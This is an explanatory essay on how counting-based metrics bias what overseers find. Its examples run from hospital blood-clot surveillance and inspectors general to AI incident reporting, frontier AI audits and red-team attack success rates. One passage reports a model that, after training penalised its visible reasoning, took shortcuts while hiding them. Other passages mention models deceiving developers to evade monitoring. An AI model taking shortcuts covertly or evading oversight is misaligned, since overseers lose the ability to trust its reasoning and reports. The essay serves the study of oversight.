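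A randomised trial can separate these explanations because it assigns patients to groups at random. In *Trauma patients at risk for venous thromboembolism who undergo routine duplex ultrasound* (2021), doctors at one American trauma centre assigned 1,989 injured patients either to regular leg scans or to scans only when a doctor had a reason to order one. They found clots below the knee in 12.5 percent of the first group and 0.8 percent of the second. The groups had a similar risk of clots, so almost all of this difference came from scanning more.

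| Source and patients | Clots found with least scanning | Clots found with most scanning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilimoria and colleagues, surgery, 2,786 hospitals | 0.50% | 1.35% | 2.7 |
| Ju and colleagues, surgery, 208 hospitals | 1.13% | 1.92% | 1.7 |
| Trauma trial, clots below the knee | 0.8% | 12.5% | 15.5 |
| Trauma trial, clots above the knee | 0.8% | 1.9% | 2.4 |

The scans may also have helped. One scanned patient had a lung clot in hospital, compared with nine of the others, but after 90 days the groups did not differ in leg clots, lung clots or deaths. A hospital that adopted the scans would have looked far worse on leg clots while its patients did at least as well.

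The bias was largest for clots below the knee and much smaller for clots above it. A metric limited to the more serious harms should therefore be less biased, but even for clots above the knee, the scanned group's figure was more than double the other group's.

The trial leaves little doubt that looking harder raises the count for trauma patients. The evidence for surgical patients is good but less direct. *Does Surveillance Bias Influence the Validity of Measures of Inpatient Complications?* (Chan, Rosen and colleagues, 2017) reviewed ten studies of clots, nine of which linked more scanning to more diagnoses, but described the evidence of bias after surgery as circumstantial. The review found only one study of any other complication, a type of bloodstream infection, and that study had a similar result.

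Some critics think clots are too rare to measure quality, even if hospitals all scanned at the same rate. MDedge's *VTE rate does not accurately measure quality of care* reports this argument from Edwin Livingston, a deputy editor of *JAMA*, which published the 2013 study. He argued that few hospitals treat enough patients for better prevention to visibly change their clot rate. The study's figures support his argument. It covered an average of about 340 patients per hospital over two years. At that size, the hospitals that scanned least would record about two clots each and those that scanned most about five, so a chance difference of one or two clots could change a hospital's rank.

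Haut and Pronovost's main remedy was to standardise how hospitals look for clots, with guidelines on which patients to scan, by what method and how often. Where that is too expensive or risky, they suggested checking whether patients who got a clot had received proper preventive care. A hospital would then be held responsible for a clot only if it had failed to provide that care, so finding more clots through vigilance would not in itself count against it.

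### What staff report and what the charts contain

An incident count depends on people as well as tests, because a nurse or doctor has to recognise that something went wrong and decide to report it. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Whittington and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of detecting harm among the same patients at three leading hospitals. Together the methods found 393 adverse events. A systematic review of patients' charts found 354 of them, according to California Healthline's *Hospital Errors 10 Times Higher Than Previously Estimated, Study Finds*. Automated safety indicators, which include Medicare's clot measure, found 35, and voluntary reports by staff found four.

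The sample of three leading hospitals was small, but a larger one gave a similar result. Kennerly, Kudyakov and da Graca (2014) reviewed charts across a large Texas health system and estimated that voluntary reports and the automated indicators would have revealed less than 5 percent of the harm that arose in its hospitals.

In the federal inspector general's review, 49 percent of harm events were missing from hospitals' systems. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that for 46 percent of the missing events, staff had not considered what happened to be harm. For another 18 percent, the hospital did not normally record that kind of event. Many hospitals had adopted narrow definitions of harm, which lower the count without making anyone safer. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones.

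The true share of missing events may be above 49 percent, because reviewers could not tell whether the hospital had captured the event in a further 16 percent of cases. Staff found most of the 94 captured events by reviewing records or monitoring patients in real time. In 2012, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* found 86 percent of events missing, but it covered only incident reporting systems. The later review also counted events captured through other kinds of surveillance, so some of the apparent improvement may come from that wider definition.

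When voluntary reports cover 1 percent of the harm, as they did at Classen's three hospitals, the report count mostly measures willingness to report. Suppose that over a year managers there convinced staff that nobody would punish them for speaking up, staff began to report one event in ten, and the hospitals used what they learned to cut harm by a quarter. Adverse events would fall from 393 to about 295, but reports would rise from four to about 29. A committee that wanted fewer reported incidents would see a sevenfold deterioration, even though patients had become safer.

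A rising count can also mean more harm. Only an independent check, such as the chart reviews, can distinguish more harm from better detection, and it requires staff time that hospitals already spend on other measures.

### Measures that take up the time

*Venous thromboembolism performance measurement in the United States*, by Braun, Kolbusz and colleagues, traces the clot measures that American hospitals have had to report since the 2000s. Staff had to extract the data for one set of six measures from medical records by hand. CMS has acknowledged the burden of its requirements, which span more than 20 quality programmes, and hospitals are moving towards electronic measures that software can compile.

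*The Volume and Cost of Quality Metric Reporting* (Saraswathula et al., 2023) counted 162 quality metrics at Johns Hopkins, a large hospital in Baltimore, and estimated that preparing and reporting them took more than 100,000 staff hours a year, or full-time work for more than 50 people. A smaller hospital would probably need fewer hours, and some of that work also helps staff improve care.

Braun and colleagues found that nobody was measuring how well hospitals diagnose clots. Most existing measures concern prevention, such as whether a patient received the right drug within a day of surgery, and staff can sometimes meet them by adding a note to the record after the patient has left. The national measures also didn't cover whether doctors treated clots appropriately.

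Missed diagnoses leave a serious gap in the clot rate. A lung clot that doctors mistake for pneumonia is never counted, so the error improves the hospital's score. The trial protocol cited earlier refers to a review of autopsies of intensive care patients, in which 28 percent revealed at least one misdiagnosis and lung clots were among the most common potentially fatal ones. The share among all patients may well be lower, because doctors choose which patients to examine after death.

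A quality department that spends its year compiling required measures has little time left to look for harm that isn't measured. The requirements may have drawn attention away from diagnosis, but there is no proof that they did. Diagnosis is hard to measure, and hospitals might have neglected it anyway. Mort recommends that committees retire some metrics to make room for others, and ask at every meeting which important risk is missing from the dashboard.

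### When AI developers count their own incidents

Developers publish failure rates from pre-release tests, and some report what their models did wrong in use. Both figures depend on how hard someone looked for failures. Suppose two developers each have AI agents that take a total of 1,000 harmful unintended actions in a year. The first developer reviews 2 percent of its agents' work and the second reviews 40 percent, and reviewers at both recognise 80 percent of the harmful actions they see. The first finds 16 incidents and the second finds 320. If both publish their totals, the more careful developer looks 20 times as dangerous.

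The same problem affects tests before release. An evaluation team that tries many ways of provoking a failure will usually report a higher failure rate than a team that asks each question once. If testing has become more thorough since last year, managers who compare the new model's rate with last year's may wrongly conclude that the model is worse.

New laws make incident counts more important. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Hiding a known incident can break the law, but California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that never notices one has nothing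 to report.

How much this rewards a developer for not looking depends on the type of incident. California's definition includes deaths and injuries that result when a developer loses control of a model. Like a clot that causes symptoms, these will probably be noticed by somebody outside the company. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Like a silent clot, such deception may harm nobody at first, and the developer's own monitoring may be the only way to find it. A developer that monitors more should therefore report more of these cases, and an official who took the reports at face value would conclude that its models were less trustworthy.

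HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that, of the 94 events in hospitals' own systems, hospitals had to report 15 to an outside authority but reported only five. Fifteen events are too few for a reliable national rate, and differing state and federal rules may have confused hospitals. But the hospitals had already recorded these harms, so better detection alone would not have gotten them reported.

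AI developers also have reasons to monitor closely. An incident that outsiders discover first can do more damage to a company than one it reports itself, and engineers need to know about failures to fix them. Few developers are large enough for these laws to cover, so regulators can ask each one how it arrived at its incident count. The most useful addition to the count would be how much of the models' activity the developer monitored, by what method, and what share of planted faults its monitors caught. A legislator who sees only the counts may praise the developer with the fewest reports, even if that developer monitored the least. With the added figures, a regulator could tell that 320 incidents from a review of 40 percent of the work and 16 from a review of 2 percent reflect the same underlying rate.

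### Shortcuts that a model stopped mentioning

A hospital can lower its count of blood clots by scanning patients less. In AI, the count of a visible fault can also fall because training to reduce it has taught the model to keep it out of sight. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

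A team judged by the number of shortcuts visible in the reasoning would have looked very successful. Google's figures are consistent with some real improvement. If the percentages are shares of all the shortcuts the model took on comparable tasks, then out of every 100 shortcuts before the penalty, the model mentioned about 89 and concealed about 11. Afterwards it would have mentioned about 35 and concealed about 20. The total would have fallen by 46 percent, less than the number of visible shortcuts did, while the number of concealed ones nearly doubled. If the percentages are shares of something else, the total may not have fallen at all.

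Google must have had a way to detect shortcuts without relying on the model's own account, because it counted ones the model didn't mention. An overseer who relied on the written reasoning alone would have found only the 61 percent that the model mentioned.

This is direct evidence about an AI model, but it comes from one training run, and the penalty applied to the model, not its overseers. Google did not report that any team's standing depended on the count. A team whose standing did depend on it would have had a reason to keep the penalty. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy accepts a higher count of visible shortcuts so that overseers can keep seeing them.

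## Judged by finished plans and satisfied clients: internal and outside auditors

An auditor checks an organisation's work and reports on it, usually for a salary or fee from that organisation. The people who pay tend to judge the auditor by whether the audit was finished on time and was useful to them. Corporate and government auditors have written a good deal about how such measures affect their work, but most of it is professional opinion. There is even less evidence on AI auditors, mainly one long proposal from people in the field and a state law whose audit requirement has not yet taken effect.

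### Whom internal auditors answer to

Internal auditors work for the organisation they check. They might test whether a bank's staff can approve their own loans, or whether a factory keeps proper safety records. The head of internal audit answers to the board and also deals daily with the senior managers whose work the department audits.

The board and senior managers help decide how an internal audit department is judged. According to guidance from the Institute of Internal Auditors (2025), an international professional body, its global standards require the head of audit to measure the department's performance, consult both groups about targets, and report the results to them at least once a year. Outside reviewers also consider these measures when they rate the department, usually once every five years.

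The usual measures of internal audit performance have changed little in fifteen years. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Measuring Internal Audit Effectiveness and Efficiency* (2010) gave a sample scorecard that included the share of planned audits completed, the number of recommendations per audit, the share of recommendations carried out by the due date, cost savings, time taken and the satisfaction of the managers audited. The 2025 guidance lists most of these again. According to a 2018 World Bank publication, the Asian Development Bank's internal audit office aimed to complete 80 percent of each year's new audits, issue reports within two months of finishing fieldwork and reach 70 percent satisfaction in feedback surveys. It also wanted managers to carry out 60 percent of its high-priority recommendations within a year.

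### What each measure rewards

A department judged by its annual plan has a reason to ignore risks that appear after it has made the plan. Suppose it has planned 20 audits, and in June the company starts using an AI system to approve payments. Examining that system would take as much time as three of the planned audits. If the auditors examine it this year, they complete 17 of the 20 and score 85 percent, whereas they could score 100 percent by leaving it until next year. With a target of 80 percent, like the Asian Development Bank's, they could examine the system and still meet the target. The institute also suggests measuring completion against the plan "as adjusted and approved", so the head of audit can ask the board to swap one audit for another.

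Counting findings has the same weakness as counting inspections. An auditor could document a dozen missing signatures in the time it takes to establish that a company's whole approval process is unsound. Managers cannot dispute a missing signature, but they will contest the broader judgement, and the dispute may count against the auditor. The institute's 2025 list of possible measures includes the share of findings that managers disagreed with and the number removed from the draft report, though the institute warns that too much emphasis on agreement can make findings look negotiable.

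The share of recommendations carried out depends on managers, who may do nothing. The institute warns that this measure may lead auditors to avoid difficult but necessary recommendations. In an invented example, an auditor has six easy recommendations, each with a 95 percent chance of being adopted, and four hard ones, each with a 30 percent chance. If the auditor makes all ten, the expected rate is 69 percent. Leaving out the hard ones raises it to 95 percent, but the organisation loses the one or two difficult repairs it would probably have made. The Asian Development Bank's separate targets for high-priority and medium-priority recommendations limit this incentive, because easy minor repairs can't make up for unfinished serious ones.

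A savings target discourages recommendations that cost money, as most new safeguards do. The UK's Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors points out that better controls may prevent future losses without reducing any current bill. Satisfaction surveys penalise bad news more directly, because managers may react defensively to an audit that exposes a major weakness and give a thorough auditor a low rating. Measures of speed, such as audits per auditor or days per audit, favour routine work. The institute warns that quality may fall along with days per audit without anyone noticing for many months.

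Combining several measures does not necessarily solve these problems. The 2025 guidance includes a scorecard for an imaginary department, in which coverage of high-risk units has 40 percent of the weight, use of data-analysis tools 30 percent, speed 20 percent and auditors' advanced degrees 10 percent. The department scores 83.8 out of 100, although only 42 percent of its planned audits concern high-risk units, against a target of 50 percent. It could gain about five points either by using data tools in 75 percent of its audits instead of 62 percent, or by raising the high-risk share to about 48 percent. The score does not depend on what the auditors find, so a board that adopted these weights and targets would reward activity and qualifications. The institute presents them only as an illustration.

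### What the profession says about its own measures

The UK institute reports that outside reviewers often find audit departments' performance measures narrow and focused on completing the plan within budget, but it does not say how many reviews this is based on. The World Bank summarises a 2009 survey of more than fifty internal auditors in Austin, Texas, in which 30 percent of departments used no performance measures and very few measured their impact. The survey is old, and its sample was small and local. It also found that measures of quality were the most common kind, which does not fit easily with the institute's account.

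The profession seems to regard measuring impact as an advanced skill. The World Bank describes a five-level model of how public-sector audit departments develop. Departments at the third level mostly measure inputs, such as costs. At the fourth they add a balanced set of measures, and only at the fifth do they measure impact. The 2025 guidance suggests one measure of impact, the share of completed recommendations that achieved their purpose, such as reducing a risk. But the audit department itself decides whether its recommendations achieved their purpose.

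These publications offer guidance and surveys, but none compares departments judged by different measures to see which find more serious faults, so their warnings remain informed opinion. The warnings are still worth taking seriously because the institutes represent auditors and have little to gain from casting doubt on the figures their members report.

### Inspectors general and the money they recover

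US inspectors general do similar work to internal auditors, but inside federal agencies and with more legal protection. Under a 1978 law, they report to both the head of the agency and Congress. The Labor Department's inspector general counted the mine inspections that the Mine Safety and Health Administration missed, and the health department's inspector general counted the cases of patient harm that hospitals failed to record.

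Supporters of these offices usually cite dollar totals and case counts. *Searching for Fraud, Waste, Abuse, and Mismanagement* (Johnson and Newcomer, 2019) reports that in fiscal 2017 the offices together produced $54.6 billion in potential savings and recoveries, 3,828 audit and evaluation reports, and 14,562 prosecutions, civil actions, contractor bans and staff disciplinary measures. Some advocates claim a return of $17 on every dollar spent. Johnson and Newcomer caution that such measures miss part of what the offices achieve and may overstate other parts. For instance, a potential saving may depend on an agency following advice it is free to reject.

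In *Monitoring Government* (1993), the political scientist Paul Light drew on interviews with former inspectors general and senior officials to discuss the political incentives around findings and the dominance of compliance monitoring, which means checking whether people followed the rules. Compliance work is attractive because a recovered payment gives an inspector general and a member of Congress a figure to announce this year. A report that an agency lacks competent staff calls for expensive repairs whose benefits may take years to appear and have no clear dollar value.

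Light told a congressional subcommittee in 1998 that "body count" measures, such as investigations conducted and fines collected, were flawed, according to Government Executive (1998). He wanted Congress to measure prevention too. The inspectors general at the hearing agreed but said prevention was difficult to measure. John Layton, formerly of the Energy Department, said it was hard to know whether an inspector's recommendation or the agency's own decision had prevented a problem.

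Later assessments make much the same complaint. *Inspectors General*, a report by the government accountability campaign group POGO, said some offices spent too much time on minor issues. It quoted John Helgerson, a former CIA inspector general: "We have to wash the big windows and ignore the little ones." According to Federal News Network, a study by the Partnership for Public Service and the accounting firm Grant Thornton found that inspectors general might be concentrating too much on narrow compliance and could achieve more by examining agencies' capabilities and results.

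Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman (2026), in *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General*, write that inspectors general are still judged mainly by arrests, indictments, savings and money recovered. They conclude that inspectors general have therefore paid far more attention to what fails in government than to what works. Lucy Lang is herself New York State's inspector general.

This is testimony, and the metrics are not the only possible cause. The law requires inspectors general to include pages of statistics in their twice-yearly reports to Congress, and Congress also orders particular reviews. POGO found that the health department's inspector general spent about 83 percent of the office's budget on protecting programmes such as Medicare from fraud, leaving the rest for drug safety, disease control and everything else. Those programmes also took about 85 percent of the department's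 own budget, so the inspector general's spending does not necessarily show a preference for recoverable money. The same office also carried out the hospital reviews, which must have taken a great deal of work and do not add to a count of money recovered.

Good performance figures may not protect an inspector general from dismissal. President Trump dismissed seventeen inspectors general at once in January 2025. Soon afterwards he dismissed the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development, the day after that office reported on the harm done by the administration's cuts to the agency. Eichenthal and colleagues call this retaliation. Clients can likewise drop a private auditor without giving a reason.

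### What an AI audit covers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of outside AI auditing. It proposes that independent auditors with secure access to confidential information should check developers' safety claims and assess their practices against agreed standards. Many of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models or insure against their failures, so they know the work first-hand but might also benefit from more demand for it.

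Practice at the end of 2025 fell well short of the proposal. Most outside evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer would. Contracts were confidential, and developers had a large say in the timing, scope and publication of results. Evaluators mostly examined a model once, before or after release, and paid much less attention to how the company made decisions. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside audit that had explicitly assessed a developer's safety culture.

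Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings can be correct for the part it examined but not for the company as a whole. Auditors may approve a developer's public chatbot while a more powerful model runs inside the company with fewer restrictions. A model may be safe when they test it and become dangerous a week later when the developer connects it to new tools. The public service may be secure while the servers that store the model are not. Brundage and colleagues also observe that auditors can easily end up examining what is simplest to assess instead of what matters most for risk. A client who wants a clean report on time has a strong incentive to steer them toward the parts that are simplest to assess.

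To make the limits of an audit clear, they propose four levels of assurance. Their cost estimates are, by their own account, very uncertain.

| Level of assurance | Duration and estimated cost | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, obvious gaps in safety documents | Systems the developer did not disclose, differences between documents and practice |
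| 2, moderate | Several months; about $1 million or more | Careless practice, selective reporting of good test results | Problems in areas they did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the auditors' own monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of |

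Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level as a minimum for advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They considered the top two not yet feasible. Anyone who counts only completed audits would favour the first level, since $1.2 million would buy two to four first-level audits but only about one at the second level. Most of the risks in the last column would then go unexamined, even though every developer could truthfully say that an independent auditor had checked it.

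AI testers may also come to be judged by the share of their recommendations that developers carry out. To show that outside testing works, Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that British and American government testers found and developers fixed before release. These fixes are a real benefit, but if funders judged testers by the number of fixes, testers would do best to look for faults that an engineer can repair in a week. Their score would fall if they recommended delaying a release or found a fault that nobody knows how to repair.

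### Access, pay and repeat work

AI auditors often depend on a developer for access to its next model, and some also depend on it for income. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors may therefore feel pressure to avoid findings that could endanger the relationship, but do not document a case in which this pressure changed a report. Confidential contracts would make such a case hard to find.

Brundage and colleagues do not consider it enough to ban payment that depends on the result, because an auditor can still lose future work. Suppose a yearly contract is worth $1 million, and a harsh report lowers the chance of renewal from 90 percent to 60 percent. The harsh report costs the auditor an expected $300,000, even though this year's fee is fixed. Suppose also that the auditor would lose $1 million in business if it were found to have left out a serious fault, but only one in five such omissions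 comes to light. Leaving out the fault costs an expected $200,000, so an auditor who cared only about money would do so. If more than 30 percent of omissions came to light, the same auditor would report the fault.

These numbers are invented, and auditors may care a great deal about their work and reputations. But there are few leading developers, so each client is unusually important. Other professions question an auditor's independence when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its annual fees. An auditor that worked only for AI developers, for equal fees, would need at least ten clients to meet the 10 percent limit and seven to meet the 15 percent limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also take on clients outside AI.

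They also recommend public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors, and an oversight body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. For the third level of assurance, they would require someone other than the developer to pay for the audit. They urge progress on alternative payment models by the end of 2026.

### Illinois's audit requirement

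Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers, and it lets the developers pay for them. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year or face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. California and New York have similar safety laws but do not require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

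The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Auditors must have access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, although the developer may make them work on its premises and restrict note-taking. The lead auditor must sign the report and disclose any conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

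The law therefore guarantees demand for auditors, because developers can no longer refuse to be audited, but each developer still chooses its auditor. The audit provisions do not stop a developer from replacing an auditor after a critical report or limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. Levi and colleagues, writing for the law firm Skadden, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the requirement begins. A trial could reveal problems early, but it could also show a developer which auditors are easiest to satisfy.

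The scope of the audit raises Light's concern about compliance monitoring. Auditors must determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, which include publishing and following a safety framework. But the developer writes the framework and sets its own thresholds for when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer with lax thresholds could follow them and receive a clean report.

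Two provisions make the audit less narrow than that. Auditors must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. They also check compliance with a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An ambitious auditor could use that ban to examine whether a developer's claims about its models are true, while a cautious one could check only that the required documents exist. By law, auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing advanced AI. Until such criteria exist, auditors will be largely free to choose between these approaches, and the client's preferences may influence the choice.

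### The case for client payment

The first advantage of having clients pay for audits is that funding can grow with the industry without a legislature having to provide it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of advanced AI. Product testing is an encouraging precedent, since manufacturers choose to pay organisations such as Underwriters Laboratories for certification when customers avoid products without it. But this works only if customers value a strict certificate more than a cheap one.

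Private auditors also have advantages in speed and access. Governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists, and AI models change quickly. A developer may show more to a firm bound by contract and confidentiality than to a regulator that could fine it, and may therefore fix faults sooner. Brundage and colleagues make the points about expertise and pace in support of private auditing in general, regardless of who pays for it. They add that relying on private auditors avoids concentrating power over AI in the government. Public funding does not guarantee good priorities either, as the SEC's September cases show.

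Most of these advantages would remain if developers paid for audits but did not choose the auditor. A public body could collect a levy from them and assign auditors from an approved list. Brundage and colleagues include funds run by regulators and industry-wide levies among the options, along with payment by insurers, but recommend none of them because there is little evidence on how well they work. A later section describes the best-known test, an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. An Illinois law already allows the state to charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law. Legislators would have to extend those fees to the audits and decide who assigns the auditors.

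## Red-teamers: paid and scored by successful attacks

A red-teamer who is paid for each successful attack has an incentive to report every failure, unlike an auditor who depends on the client for work and so has a reason to keep the report mild. But paying for successes also favours the failures that are quickest to produce. Several studies have examined AI red-teaming, though nobody seems to have measured how pay changes what red-teamers look for. The best evidence on pay comes from rewards for finding flaws in ordinary software.

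### How an exercise is set up

Whoever commissions a red-team exercise first gives the attackers a brief on what the model is not supposed to do. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 with automated ones. Some briefs asked for any harmful behaviour. Others named one risk, such as cybersecurity, and divided it into defined categories.

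The organiser also decides how much access and time red-teamers get. Most attackers use the model much as a paying customer would, although experts sometimes get a version without its safeguards. Time limits range from thirty minutes to two weeks. The attacker, another person or a second AI model then judges whether each response was harmful.

Rewards vary just as widely. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, an essay that draws on their earlier research, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) describe four groups of red-teamers. Employees have a salary and job security, but may be unable to refuse an assignment or speak publicly about their findings. Outside experts often receive prestige, job opportunities or free use of the model instead of money. Companies also hire crowdworkers, who do small tasks online, and some exercises rely on volunteers, such as the more than 2,000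 people who attacked leading models at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. Gillespie and colleagues add that employers seldom reward red-teamers for knowing about languages, law or history, so red-teaming may miss harms that only people with such knowledge would recognize.

### What an attack success rate measures

Many exercises measure an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as producing the unwanted behaviour. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading. Researchers often try each harmful request several times and count it as a success if any try works. The reported rate is then the share of requests that worked at least once, which rises with the number of tries.

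If each try independently has a 5 percent chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The rate rises from 5 percent only because there are more tries, and the model is exactly as safe as before. The table compares it with a safer model.

| Tries allowed per request | Success rate, 5 percent chance per try | Success rate, 2 percent chance per try |
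|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 5 | 23% | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | 18% |
| 50 | 92% | 64% |

A tester who allowed 50 tries on the safer model and ten on the other would report attack success rates of 64 and 40 percent, and so rank the safer model as less safe. Nobody could correct this error from the published rates alone, because a rate of 5 percent on a single try could mean that every request works one time in twenty, or that one request in twenty works every time. Ten tries raise the rate to 40 percent in the first case and leave it at 5 percent in the second.

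Chouldechova and colleagues found this mistake in published research. One study reported a success rate of 89 percent for a new attack method and 31 percent for an established one. But its researchers had collected 392 responses to each request with the new method and only one final response with the established one. A request with a 1 percent chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98 percent of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

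They also sent an older open model 160 supposedly harmful requests, 50 times each, without an attack method. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In another team's comparison of 17 attack methods, the best reached 88 percent on the same model. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of that method's apparent effectiveness may have come from the number of tries.

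Two attack success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing, with the same kind of goal and the same number of tries. They must also be accurate, which depends on the requests and the judge. One of the 160 requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten concerned political activities, and Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. If a model answered all ten, the attack success rate in that category would be 100 percent, although few people would call the model dangerous.

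The judge's mistakes can also create a difference between two equally safe models. The expected rate is

(share of real successes the judge recognises × true rate) + (share of failed attacks the judge wrongly counts × (1 − true rate))

In an example from the paper, attacks on two models succeed half the time and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both, yet the success rates expected from its verdicts are 46 percent for the first model and 60 percent for the second. This happens if the judge recognises 76 percent of real successes on the first model and counts 16 percent of failures as successes, while on the second it recognises 90 percent of successes and miscounts 30 percent of failures. In practice, two automated judges often mistook one older Claude model's safe way of responding for harm, an error they rarely made with other models.

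An overseer judged by a success rate can therefore change it without changing the model or lying. A red team can raise the rate by allowing more tries, and a safety team can lower it by allowing fewer. Chouldechova and colleagues describe weak methods in research papers and do not accuse anyone of doing this on purpose. They also found that papers often define the rate ambiguously, which would make it hard to notice if someone did.

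### Why easy harms dominate the count

Red-teamers usually have some choice about what to attack, and being paid or scored by the number of successes influences that choice. Suppose a red-teamer has 40 hours and earns $50 for each success. A familiar kind of harmful answer takes half an hour to produce, so 40 hours earns $4,000. A subtle form of deception takes the full 40 hours to investigate and has a 25 percent chance of success, so it earns $12.50 on average. Success at the second task would have to pay $16,000 to make it equally attractive, or more if the red-teamer dislikes an uncertain income. If the red-teamer chooses the first task, the developer receives 80 examples of a fault that it may have understood after five.

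Red-teamers also have a reason to favour harms that are easy to demonstrate, because they may not be paid for a disputed success. Judges are more likely to agree that an answer contains an insult than that it relies on a stereotype.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) studied six public cases of red-teaming on models now long out of date. Some attackers with limited time kept returning to the same risk because it easily produced harmful answers. Crowds concentrated on such risks, and more complicated ones may have gone completely untested. Experts, who had more time and computing power, chose different risks and explored them in more detail. At least one of the crowd exercises paid by the hour, so payment per success cannot fully explain the focus on easy risks. Short time limits and the attackers' own knowledge probably mattered too.

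Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, wrote that rewards for easily identified harms can make this clustering worse, but they did not test the claim. They sorted samples of conversations from three red-team exercises into 20 topics, and did the same with real conversations that users had flagged for bad model behavior. Advice and recommendations made up 30 percent of the flagged conversations, but 0.5 percent of those from an early Anthropic exercise and 0.4 percent of those from DEF CON. The gap suggests that attackers' successes are a poor guide to what goes wrong in ordinary use. It does not prove that the red-teamers chose badly, because users may flag an answer that is merely useless, while a red team should look for rarer and more serious harm.

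Weidinger and colleagues ran the third exercise themselves. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a model, following instructions that combined details at random, such as which rule to make the model break and which demographic group to target. Participants were paid for their time, so they had no reason to rush. Judging by eye from a map of the conversations, the researchers report less clustering than in the other two exercises. However, the three most common topics made up 56 percent of their sample, compared with 52 percent for Anthropic's and 43 percent for DEF CON's. This was partly deliberate, since they had chosen to concentrate on hate speech and stereotypes. The random instructions steered people to the chosen risks, but advice and recommendations still made up only 1.3 percent of the conversations.

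### What the brief itself changes

If instructions can steer red-teamers, whoever writes the instructions partly decides what the exercise will find. In a November 2026 study, Feffer and colleagues measured this effect with AI attackers. They took five real briefs, including ones from Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, and had a model rewrite each for physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy. Each harm was named at three levels of specificity, which made 45 briefs. The attacking model wrote 100 attacks for each brief and used them against five target models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 produced usable results, and a single AI judge scored them all.

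| Feature of the brief | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| How precisely it named the harm | Broad 18.3%, narrower 16.1%, very specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Explicit definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

Some differences were larger than the averages suggest. On the biggest and best-guarded target model, attacks succeeded 13.9 percent of the time when the brief covered physical harm in general and 5.3 percent when it covered a specific danger. A team paid for each success would therefore earn more from a vague brief on that model, even if the client most needed to know about the specific danger. On average, changing the kind of harm in the brief changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as changing the target model, which changed them by 1.31.

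These effects are reliable but modest. The features in the table explained about 6 percent of the variation in whether an attack succeeded, and adding the target model, the kind of harm and the original brief raised this to about 10 percent. The evidence on how precisely to name the harm comes from an experiment, but the evidence on length, examples and definitions is weaker because those features were part of the five original briefs, which also differed in other ways.

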